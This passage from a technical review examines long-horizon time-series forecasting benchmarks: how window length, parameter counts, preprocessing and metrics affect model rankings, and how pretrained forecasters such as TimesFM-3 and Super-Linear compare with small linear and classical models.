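Ait Yahia and colleagues also averaged the results CycleNet's developers released for the linear version of the model. Each score below is an average over five random seeds and the four horizons.

| Dataset | L = 96 | L = 336 | L = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.430 |
| ETTm1 | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Weather | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| Electricity | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
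| Traffic | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.406 |

On Traffic the longer window alone cuts the error by 16%. In the comparison where every model read 720 steps, the best and worst models on Traffic were only 8% apart. On ETTh1, however, the error is lowest at 336 steps, probably because one year of training data is too little for a layer that reads 720.

Many papers give every model an input window of 96 steps. According to Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the TimesNet paper did this in 2023 for fairness, although Zeng and colleagues had already reported that DLinear underfits with windows shorter than 336 steps. On Weather at H = 96, papers using the common settings list an error of about 0.196 for DLinear. Papers that tuned it list 0.176, and Brigato and colleagues reached 0.168 with their own search. The common settings therefore make DLinear look about 15% worse than it is.

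The same convention can make a small model look better than it is. *Does Scaling Law Apply in Time Series Forecasting?* (Li, Chen and Tang, 2025) reports that its model, ALinear, beats large networks with less than 1% of their parameters. ALinear modifies DLinear by making the length of the moving average depend on the horizon and shrinking the seasonal forecast at later time steps. It has 2LH + 2H + 4 parameters, four more than DLinear, and is still a linear map once trained.

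Li, Chen and Tang gave every model 96 input steps, even to forecast 960. With hourly data, that is four days, which contain little that a large network could use but a linear map could not. The result is therefore weak evidence against scaling, especially since PatchTST's main advantage is that it keeps improving as the input window grows. They also propose an efficiency score that accounts for the number of parameters, which is useful only if papers count parameters in the same way.

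### Conflicting parameter counts

Ait Yahia and colleagues built each model from its official code and compared its size with published figures. The table's figures are for a 720-step window on Electricity, except the last row, which is for Traffic.

| Model | Published in | H | Published size | Size from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FITS | SparseTSF paper | 720 | 10,500 | 21,000 |
| FITS | TimeBase paper | 720 | 133,600 | 21,000 |
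| FITS | PhaseFormer paper | 96 | 462 | 11,800 |
| SparseTSF | PhaseFormer paper | 96 | 4,509 | 145 |
| SparseTSF | PhaseFormer paper | 96 | 17,949 | 145 |

The largest and smallest sizes for FITS differ by a factor of 289, and the horizon explains less than a factor of two. The papers do not explain their counts. A FITS layer with k input and k′ output frequencies has k′(k + 1) complex parameters. At L = 720, a layer with 20 input frequencies and H = 96 has 22 output frequencies and exactly 462 parameters. A layer with H = 720 and the 258 input frequencies needed to include eight daily harmonics has 133,644. Both papers therefore seem to have counted each complex parameter once and used very different cutoffs.

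If so, the 462-parameter version forecasts poorly. The shortest period it keeps is about 38 hours, so it cannot represent a daily cycle. The PhaseFormer paper reports an average error of 0.172 for FITS on Electricity, which a model without the daily cycle could hardly reach. That paper probably took the size and the accuracy from different configurations.

The SparseTSF figures in the PhaseFormer paper probably differ because Niu and colleagues apparently used a nonlinear version, which replaces SparseTSF's small matrix with an MLP. At H = 96 the MLP maps 30 past values to four future ones. With 128 hidden units it has 30 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 4 + 4 = 4,484 parameters, and the 25 filter weights bring the total to 4,509. With 512 hidden units the total is 17,949. On Traffic the nonlinear version averaged 0.413, no better than the 0.405 that the linear version reached in its own paper with the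 older test code. The 0.413 should not count as the score of a 145-parameter model.

PhaseFormer's own size is also uncertain. Its paper lists 1,156 parameters for most datasets, but the released script for Traffic builds a model with about 38,700 at H = 96 and 276,000 at longer horizons. Ait Yahia and colleagues could not determine which version produced the Traffic scores. The broad ordering by size still holds, because even at the largest plausible sizes, FITS, SparseTSF and TimeBase are at least 75 times smaller than the Transformers in the comparison.

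### TFB: which data suit which model

Qiu and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks relied on about ten datasets, mostly of traffic and electricity. Their benchmark, TFB (Time series Forecasting Benchmark), has 8,068 single series and 25 multivariate datasets from ten domains, including banking, health, stock markets and the web. They ran 21 methods on the single series and 14 on the multivariate datasets, with the same data splits and test code for all. The methods include classical ones that deep learning papers usually leave out, such as vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts each channel as a weighted sum of the recent values of all channels.

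| Dataset | VAR | Linear regression | NLinear | PatchTST | Crossformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ (shares) | 0.462 | 0.616 | 0.522 | 0.567 | 0.745 |
| Wind (energy) | 0.620 | 0.583 | 0.640 | 0.652 | 0.590 |
| ILI (influenza) | 1.012 | 4.856 | 0.919 | 0.835 | 1.096 |

VAR has the lowest error on NASDAQ, and ordinary linear regression has the lowest on Wind. Linear regression does badly on ILI while NLinear does well, probably because the level of the series changes.

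Qiu and colleagues also measured six properties of each dataset, such as how strong its trend is and how much its distribution shifts over time. Linear models did well on data with a rising trend or large shifts. Transformers did better on data with marked seasonality, nonlinear patterns or stretches that closely resemble each other. Models that use links between channels did much better on datasets with strongly correlated channels.

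The result on seasonality is consistent with the proof that a linear map can forecast any exact cycle, because real cycles are not exact and a linear map applies the same weights every day.

### The search for a best model

Brigato and colleagues are sceptical of such guidelines, partly because TFB's analysis of data properties uses only the 96-step horizon. They compared DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer on 14 datasets. The papers that introduced these models had reported wins in most comparisons, including 87.5% for PatchTST and 93.8% for TimeMixer under common settings. iTransformer's share of wins rose from 33.3% to 71.4% when its paper averaged the four similar ETT datasets into one.

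For each task, Brigato and colleagues tried 40 combinations of look-back (96 to 512 steps), width, depth and learning rate, chose the one that did best on validation data, and trained it with three random seeds. That took more than 3,500 training runs. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), covers eight models and about 5,000 networks.

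The five models were nearly tied. Their average ranks by MSE ranged from 2.93 to 3.21, and five equally good models would each average 3. DLinear beat each of the other four on six or seven of the 14 datasets.

The average error gives a different impression because one dataset dominates it. iTransformer averaged 0.57 over all 14 datasets, ahead of TimeXer (0.71), PatchTST (0.74) and DLinear (0.80). Without MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, all four averaged between 0.48 and 0.51. TimeMixer averaged 2,408 because its training failed to converge on the Exchange dataset.

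Leaving out a horizon also changed the winner. These are the average errors on the four ETT datasets, Weather and Exchange:

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 |
| 336 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 |

The rows imply that DLinear's error was 0.68 at 336 steps and 0.47 at 720. Error normally grows with the horizon, so DLinear probably had a bad result on one dataset at 336 steps, which can happen even in a careful study with three seeds. DLinear comes first in the third row because that row leaves out its worst horizon.

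Brigato and colleagues built a model, iPatch, to show how easily researchers can claim a new best model. It combines iTransformer's attention between channels with attention between cycles, and it had the best average rank of the six models. A Friedman test, which checks whether ranks differ by more than chance would produce, gave a p-value of 0.95, so there was no evidence that the ranks differed.

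They also compared the models in pairs with a sign test, which counts how many datasets each model wins. They found only one significant difference, with iPatch beating iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets and a reported p-value of 0.05. That result is also doubtful, because an exact two-sided calculation gives 0.057, and with 15 pairs, chance alone would produce about one result this extreme.

The tests have little power, however. A model that was better on two thirds of all datasets would win on 11 or more of 14 only about a quarter of the time. So the study finds that no model has been shown to be best, without showing that the models are equally good.

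Brigato and colleagues recommend tuning every baseline, publishing the settings, using standard test procedures and reporting statistical tests before claiming an improvement. They also want the field to look for datasets that clearly separate the models, since only MotorImagery and a set of benzene measurements did. They expect critics to object that their tuning was imperfect or that some models do win consistently on particular datasets. They answer that imperfect tuning supports their point, because small changes in set-up can reorder the models, and that success in one narrow setting does not make a model generally better.

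### Preprocessing inside and outside the model

Many rankings reflect preprocessing as much as architecture. PatchTST's lead over DLinear on ETTh2, for example, came mostly from normalisation. Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, call this a structural preprocessing bias and measure it on 29,000 M4 series. They combined 11 models with 16 pipelines, each using a different combination of four optional steps: a transformation that evens out the variance, seasonal differencing (subtracting the value one cycle earlier), ordinary differencing and standard scaling.

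When every series went through the same simple pipeline, models with built-in preprocessing, such as PatchTST and ARIMA, had the lowest errors. Linear regression and XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) improved substantially when the pipeline included differencing. Choosing the pipeline separately for each series cut errors by 27 to 87%. Models without built-in preprocessing improved most, which made the simpler ones competitive.

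The size of these gains is uncertain. Which of 16 pipelines scores best on a short series depends partly on luck, and 24,000 of the 29,000 series are quarterly, with about 100 values each and a forecast horizon of eight steps. The direction of the gains agrees with the long-horizon evidence on ETTh2, where normalising each window more than halved the error of a plain linear map.

### What a low MSE measures

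A model minimizes its expected MSE by forecasting the average of all the futures that could follow its input window. Suppose a spike of height 4 is equally likely in either of the next two hours, and the other hour will be 0. A forecast of 2 for both hours always has an MSE of 4. A forecast of 4 and then 0 has an MSE of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, or 8 on average. The flat forecast has the lower expected MSE, although two hours of 2 will never occur. An operator who needs to prepare for the spike might prefer the forecast that includes one.

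Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue from cases like this that a lower average error does not necessarily make a forecast more useful. They want papers to report not only accuracy but also whether forecasts preserve the trend and seasonal pattern, and whether they lead to better decisions. They also suggest examining errors window by window, because an average hides the few windows with abrupt changes. On ETTh2, for example, a few dozen windows at the end of the test period can decide whether PatchTST or FEDformer ranks first. Their paper includes no experiment on how rankings would change under the new criteria, so it is unclear whether the criteria would favour small or large models.

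Wang (*Noise Titration*, 2026) criticizes the benchmark data as well as the metric. Each benchmark contains only one history, so a model may score well only because that history's disruptions happened to suit it. Wang instead simulates systems with known equations, changes their parameters at chosen times and adds random noise of known size, so the correct distribution of future values is known exactly. If a model's errors match that distribution at a noise level of 0.001 but not at 0.0001, its precision limit is 0.001.

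Wang's results also show how averaging can hide failure. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the large pretrained model Chronos-2 had an MSE of 54.9 at 64 steps and 92.8 at 192. The MSE of Wang's own model, Fern, rose from 1.34 to 11.6. Chronos-2's error grew by a smaller factor only because its forecasts were already close to the long-run average and could not get much worse. The comparison favours Fern because it was trained on each system and Chronos-2 was not. It also includes no linear forecaster, so it does not show how a small model would perform.

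Ait Yahia and colleagues recommend including a naive forecast in every results table, because it shows how large an improvement is. It is easy to add and needs no new data. On Electricity at H = 96, the folded linear map, with 120 weights, achieves about 94% of PatchTST's improvement over repeating the previous day. On Exchange, where repeating past values beats the linear maps, small differences between models are almost no evidence of forecasting skill.

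### Which findings hold up

Some findings do not depend on benchmark scores, such as the algebraic proof that DLinear, NLinear, RLinear and unfiltered FITS are nearly the same model.

Linear models also beat the Transformers of 2022 on Electricity and Traffic, by 15 to 30%, far more than the test bug could produce on datasets of that size. Part of that margin came from the longer look-back window, but even with the best of six window lengths, the older Transformers trailed PatchTST by more than DLinear does. On ETTh2, however, FEDformer has a lower error than DLinear on the complete test set.

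A gap of 1 to 3% is too small to rank two models reliably, whichever one is ahead. Most comparisons on the ETT datasets have gaps this small, and the hourly test period is only four months long, enough for four non-overlapping horizons of 720 steps. Repeating a run with several seeds measures how much training varies, but not whether the models would rank differently on another four months of data.

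There is a good case for keeping common benchmarks despite these faults. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto accept that standardisation has made models easier to compare, and Qiu and colleagues point to ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision. Most of the corrections relied on shared data. Students in Denmark could reproduce the FITS scores closely because the datasets, splits and metric were standard, and researchers could see the effect of the test bug because everyone scored the same windows. New collections such as *It's TIME* (2026), with 50 datasets and 98 tasks, widen the range of data while keeping a common procedure.

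The lead of attention models on Traffic is one of the few small gaps with some independent support. It remains when all models use 720 input steps, and two teams measured nearly the same score for PatchTST. The test bug removes at most about 1% of the windows at a batch size of 32. Brigato and colleagues (2025) found a near-tie between DLinear and the Transformers, but their 14 datasets do not include Traffic, where linear models do worst.

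## Large and small pretrained forecasting models

The models covered so far train on past data from the dataset they forecast. A pretrained forecaster trains once on a large collection of series from many fields, then forecasts new series without further training (zero-shot forecasting). This is hard for simple models. For example, a linear map trained on hourly data puts its large weights 24 steps apart, but a day of 15-minute data has 96 steps, so the weights would fall on the wrong times of day.

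### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

The best-known pretrained forecasters are Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) introduced the newest TimesFM on 31 August 2026. The model is a Transformer with 330 million parameters, and Google trained it on more than a trillion values. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026), the training data consist of public datasets, Wikipedia page-view counts, Google search trends and artificial series.

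TimesFM-3 normalises each series and cuts it into patches of 32 steps, so 960 hourly values become 30 patches. It then alternates between attention over time within each series, where each patch can use only itself and earlier patches, and attention across series at the same moment, which lets a planned promotion affect a sales forecast. To forecast, the model appends blank patches for the future and fills them all in one pass.

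For each future step, the model outputs nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the median is the point forecast. If the 90th percentile is 120, the true value should be at most 120 nine times out of ten. Many recent pretrained forecasters learn such quantiles with the pinball loss. For the 90th percentile, this loss is 0.9 for each unit the true value is above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit it is below. With a forecast of 120, the loss is 9 if the true value is 130 and 1 if it is 110. This difference pushes the forecast up until the true value exceeds it one time in ten.

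Attention computes new weights for each input window, so the model can use the patch from one cycle earlier, regardless of the cycle's length.

Forecasting models can be pretrained without real data. In *Timestral*, Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 5 to 209 million parameters entirely on artificial series with trends, cycles, noise and jumps in level. A much shorter second stage mixed in real series. In their account, the model learns from the artificial data which processes are plausible, then uses the history of a new series to identify which of them fit. Training can also take fairly little computation. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 102 million parameters in 28 hours on four graphics processors.

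### Forecasters built around language models

In an earlier approach, researchers fed patches of a time series to a language model pretrained on text, such as GPT-2, and trained mainly the input and output layers around it. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested three of these forecasters in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*. In one version, they removed the language model and passed the embedded input straight to the output layer. In others, they replaced it with a single attention layer or a single Transformer block, trained from scratch. These reduced versions were much faster and, in most cases, had lower error.

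*Super-Linear* (Nochumsohn, Marshanski and colleagues, 2025) lists average MSEs for GPT4TS, which contains a language model, of 0.428 on ETTh1, 0.236 on Weather and 0.167 on Electricity. PatchTST, which has no language model, averages 0.413, 0.225 and 0.169, so its error is lower on ETTh1 and Weather and slightly higher on Electricity.

Tan and colleagues tested whether knowledge learned from text helps forecasting, so their result is not evidence against models pretrained on time series. The first Chronos used a language model's architecture but not its weights, and most later models were also trained directly on time series. Language models might still help choose between forecasting models, although a simple rule did this as well as a language model in the cycle-length experiment by Miao and colleagues.

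### GIFT-Eval

Most developers of pretrained forecasters report scores on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 tasks that each combine one dataset, one sampling rate and one horizon. The data cover seven domains and sampling rates from seconds to years. Meyer and colleagues count 23 datasets, while Sikder and Pillutla (2026) count 28 in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, presumably because they count parts of larger collections separately.

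The benchmark measures two errors. MASE scores the point forecast. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores the whole range of quantiles, by averaging the pinball loss over nine of them. GIFT-Eval divides each error by the seasonal naive forecast's error on the same task and takes the geometric mean over the 97 tasks. Two tasks with ratios of 0.5 and 0.8 would give √0.4, or 0.63. A score of 1 therefore means no better than repeating the last cycle. These are some of the zero-shot scores that Meyer and colleagues compiled in September 2026:

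| Model | Parameters | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.456 | 0.667 |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.474 | 0.687 |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | 2.45 billion | 0.476 | 0.696 |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.485 | 0.698 |
| Toto 2.0, 22M version | 21.9 million | 0.496 | 0.719 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 11.4 million | 0.516 | 0.728 |
| Seasonal naive | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In October, Petralia and colleagues reported that their 209-million-parameter Timestral model beat all these models. It also ranked first among the models they compared on two other collections, TIME and fev-bench.

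The public leaderboard looks different because it also admits agentic pipelines, which select or combine several forecasters for each series. These pipelines held all of the top ten places in September, and nine of the ten had no declared code for reproducing them. Timestral ranked 11th in November.

The leaderboard cannot reliably separate models this close together. It sorts entries by their average rank on MASE, and Sikder and Pillutla calculated that its datasets can reliably detect only differences of at least about 6.8 rank places between two top entries. The median gap between neighbours in the top ten was 0.91. Results on tasks from the same dataset tend to be correlated, so the 97 tasks amount to 28 independent draws. New submissions can also change the order of existing entries. Over 141 updates, they reversed 20 pairs in the top ten although nobody had rerun either model. When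 Sikder and Pillutla scored entries by the geometric mean instead, they could not separate 16 entries, including TimesFM-3, from the leader.

Pretrained models are much closer in accuracy to each other than to trivial methods. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) splits the short-horizon tasks into eight groups of series. TimesFM-3's error was 30 to 49% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, depending on the group, and extending a linear trend did worse than the seasonal naive forecast in all eight.

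A pretrained model may score higher partly because it saw the test data during pretraining. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets had never appeared in any model's pretraining data. Seventeen GIFT-Eval entries have declared leakage of this kind, but none was in the top ten.

### Classical models fitted to each series

To avoid leakage, Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 test series from nine known processes, with 24 to 200 steps of history and a 12-step horizon. They compared TimesFM-3 with automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing (which forecasts from averages that favour recent values), the Theta method, the average of these three forecasts, and the seasonal naive forecast. They gave the true cycle length to the classical methods but not to TimesFM-3.

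Across 36 combinations of process and history length, TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE in 16, ARIMA in 10, the seasonal naive forecast in four, and the other three classical methods in two each. TimesFM-3 was also the safest choice, because its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best error in at least one combination.

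The classical methods were clearly more accurate in some cases. On series from a seasonal ARIMA process with at least four cycles of history, automatic ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% below TimesFM-3's. Even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 on that process at every history length. On intermittent demand, where most values are zero, TimesFM-3 did no better than a forecast that used the past values directly as the set of possible outcomes.

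TimesFM-3's worst failure was at a longer horizon of 48 steps, on data whose growth had levelled off near 200. Its average forecast fell to 128 by the last step, giving a MASE of 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last value and 2.51 for ARIMA. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast a decline.

Real data gave a similar picture. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 18 months of 1,000 monthly series from M4, first with only the most recent history and then with all of it. These are the MASEs:

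| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

Pretraining helped most when the history was short. Two yearly cycles are too few to estimate a seasonal model, and on the simulated data with 24 steps the automatic methods almost always chose a model without a cycle. With four cycles, the classical average matched the pretrained models. Four entries from the 2018 M4 competition beat every pretrained model on the full histories.

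Pretrained models may have been trained on some of the M4 data, so the cleanest test on real data used 101 monthly macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data. ARIMA had the lowest MASE at 0.540, followed by the classical average at 0.556 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607. The differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that TimesFM-3's 330 million parameters helped on series with 20 years of history.

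### Tiny Time Mixers and LightGTS

IBM's Tiny Time Mixers start at about 1 million parameters and use MLPs instead of attention, following IBM's version of TSMixer. The second release, R2, scored 1.020 on GIFT-Eval according to Nochumsohn and colleagues, slightly worse than repeating the last cycle. The third release did much better. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists it fifth among the pretrained models on the leaderboard in April 2026, with Chronos-2 first. Both models were pretrained on some of the GIFT-Eval training data, which may have inflated their scores. IBM Research recommends the third release for its speed of thousands of forecasts per second.

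LightGTS, an ICML 2025 model with a few million parameters, builds on the same idea as period folding. It sets the patch length to one cycle of the series, so a patch covers a day whether the data are hourly or arrive every 15 minutes. The model can then learn one set of daily patterns from datasets with different sampling rates. In the paper's experiments, it had lower errors than larger pretrained models on nine datasets.

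### Super-Linear: choosing among linear maps

Super-Linear, which Nochumsohn and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, tests whether linear maps alone can make a pretrained forecaster. It has 2.5 million parameters and works as follows:

1. **Linear experts.** Each expert is an RLinear model that maps 512 past steps to the next 96 and specialises in one cycle length, such as 24 steps. To get enough training data for every cycle length, Nochumsohn and colleagues stretch and compress real series by interpolation. An hourly series with a 24-step daily cycle becomes a series with a 96-step cycle when they insert three values between each pair of readings.
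2. **Extra experts.** After training these experts separately, they freeze them and add 12 more linear layers, which learn patterns that the frozen ones miss. Two further experts have no weights to learn and forecast the last value and the window's mean.
3. **The router.** The model measures the strength of each frequency in the window with a Fourier transform. A small linear layer turns these strengths into one score per expert.
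4. **The mixture.** The model keeps the 12 highest scores, converts them into weights that sum to 1 and averages those experts' forecasts. If it kept only two experts, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. Forecasts of 10 and 14 would then combine to 11.1.

For horizons beyond 96 steps, the model feeds its own forecasts back in as input. Each expert has 512 × 96 + 96 = 49,248 parameters, and there seem to be 37 specialised experts besides the 12 extra ones. Together the experts have 2.41 million parameters, and the router adds about 13,000.

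The router makes Super-Linear nonlinear, because the effective weight matrix changes with the input window. The router's choices are also easy to inspect. On Electricity it mostly picks the 24-step expert, and on Weather it favours the 144-step expert and often also the one that repeats the last value.

The table compares zero-shot MSEs from Nochumsohn and colleagues, averaged over the four horizons, with those of TimeBase, the tiny folded linear model. Niu and colleagues trained TimeBase on each dataset with a 720-step window. "Moirai" in the table is the first version, not Moirai 2.0.

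| Dataset | Moirai (91M) | Tiny Time Mixers R2 (4.2M) | Super-Linear (2.5M) | TimeBase, trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.407 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| ETTh2 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.339 | 0.347 |
| ETTm1 | 0.407 | 0.411 | 0.382 | 0.356 |
| ETTm2 | 0.312 | 0.290 | 0.273 | 0.250 |
| Weather | 0.288 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.227 |
| Electricity | 0.188 | 0.209 | 0.172 | 0.167 |
| Traffic | – | 0.559 | 0.461 | 0.418 |

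Super-Linear beat Moirai, a model 36 times its size, on all six datasets where both have a score. TimeBase beat Moirai by 3 to 21%, and tuned linear regression has also beaten Chronos Base. On these datasets, a small model trained on local data was therefore a better choice than the pretrained models of 2024. The comparison with Moirai slightly favours TimeBase, which used a longer input window and trained directly on squared error. Newer pretrained models are not included because their developers mostly report other benchmarks.

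Compared with TimeBase, Super-Linear does worst on Traffic, possibly because of the router's input. The router receives the strengths of the frequencies in a window, which reveal daily and weekly cycles but not their timing. A window that ends on a Friday gives the router almost the same input as one that ends on a Tuesday, so it cannot switch to different weights for the weekend.

On GIFT-Eval, Super-Linear scored a MASE of 0.857, much better than Tiny Time Mixers R2. Its error was still 28% higher than that of TimesFM-3 and 18% higher than that of Moirai 2.0, which has 11.4 million parameters. Linear experts are therefore nearly sufficient for the long, regular series in the standard benchmarks but fall clearly short on GIFT-Eval's wider range of data. Nochumsohn and colleagues expect Super-Linear to struggle with highly nonlinear or chaotic series.

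### What scale buys

Increasing a model's size alone improves accuracy only slightly. The version of Toto 2.0 with 2.45 billion parameters has a MASE only 3% lower than the version with 21.9 million. The Timestral model with 28 million parameters beat the largest Toto on all three benchmarks, so training data and design probably matter more than size. *CITRAS-FM* (2026) reports a pretrained model with 7 million parameters that forecasts in under 0.1 seconds on a CPU and is the most accurate model with under 10 million parameters on fev-bench.

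Pretrained Transformers can also use a very long history. TimesFM-3 accepts more than 15,000 past steps, and its parameter count does not depend on window length. A full linear map from 15,360 steps to 720 would have 11 million weights to learn from a single dataset. Sikder and Pillutla cut the history to 512 steps on 70 GIFT-Eval tasks, and the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and the first Toto rose by 15%. On a subset of 12 tasks, TimesFM-3's error rose by 32%. These increases exceed the 12% spread between first and tenth place on the leaderboard, so a comparison that gives every model 512 steps removes much of what the large models offer.

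The other main gains from pretrained models are ease of use and a measure of uncertainty. Small linear models train quickly (least squares fits one to ETTh1 in seconds), but they need more history than a shop with 24 months of sales has. DLinear, RLinear and SparseTSF also output a single value per step, whereas a grid operator may need to know how high demand could go. Averaged over the nine simulated processes, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained the true value 80 to 83% of the time, depending on the length of the history. In individual cases the figure ranged from 58 to 92%, so the intervals need checking on local data. A linear model could also produce quantiles, using the pinball loss and a separate matrix for each quantile, but it would still need enough history to train on.

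### What scale costs

Petralia and colleagues found that, on one CPU core, their largest Timestral model forecasts 3.5 series per second and their smallest forecasts 106, given 2,048 past steps and a 96-step horizon. At those rates, forecasting all 321 customers in the Electricity dataset would take about 92 seconds with the largest model and 3 seconds with the smallest. TimeBase forecasts all of them in about a millisecond, though on different hardware and with a 720-step window and a 720-step horizon.

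For hourly forecasts in a data centre, 92 seconds on one core is little computing time, and Petralia and colleagues estimate that 2 to 32 cores could forecast 100,000 series every 15 minutes. Computing time and memory matter much more on a sensor's own processor. The smallest Timestral takes up 21 megabytes, while SparseTSF's 925 weights take up less than 4 kilobytes.

Some drawbacks of large pretrained models are unrelated to computing. Google licenses TimesFM-3's weights for non-commercial use only. The model's errors are also harder to trace than those of a linear map, where an engineer can see which past values produced a forecast. Ebrahim and colleagues could not determine why TimesFM-3 forecast a decline on a flat series.
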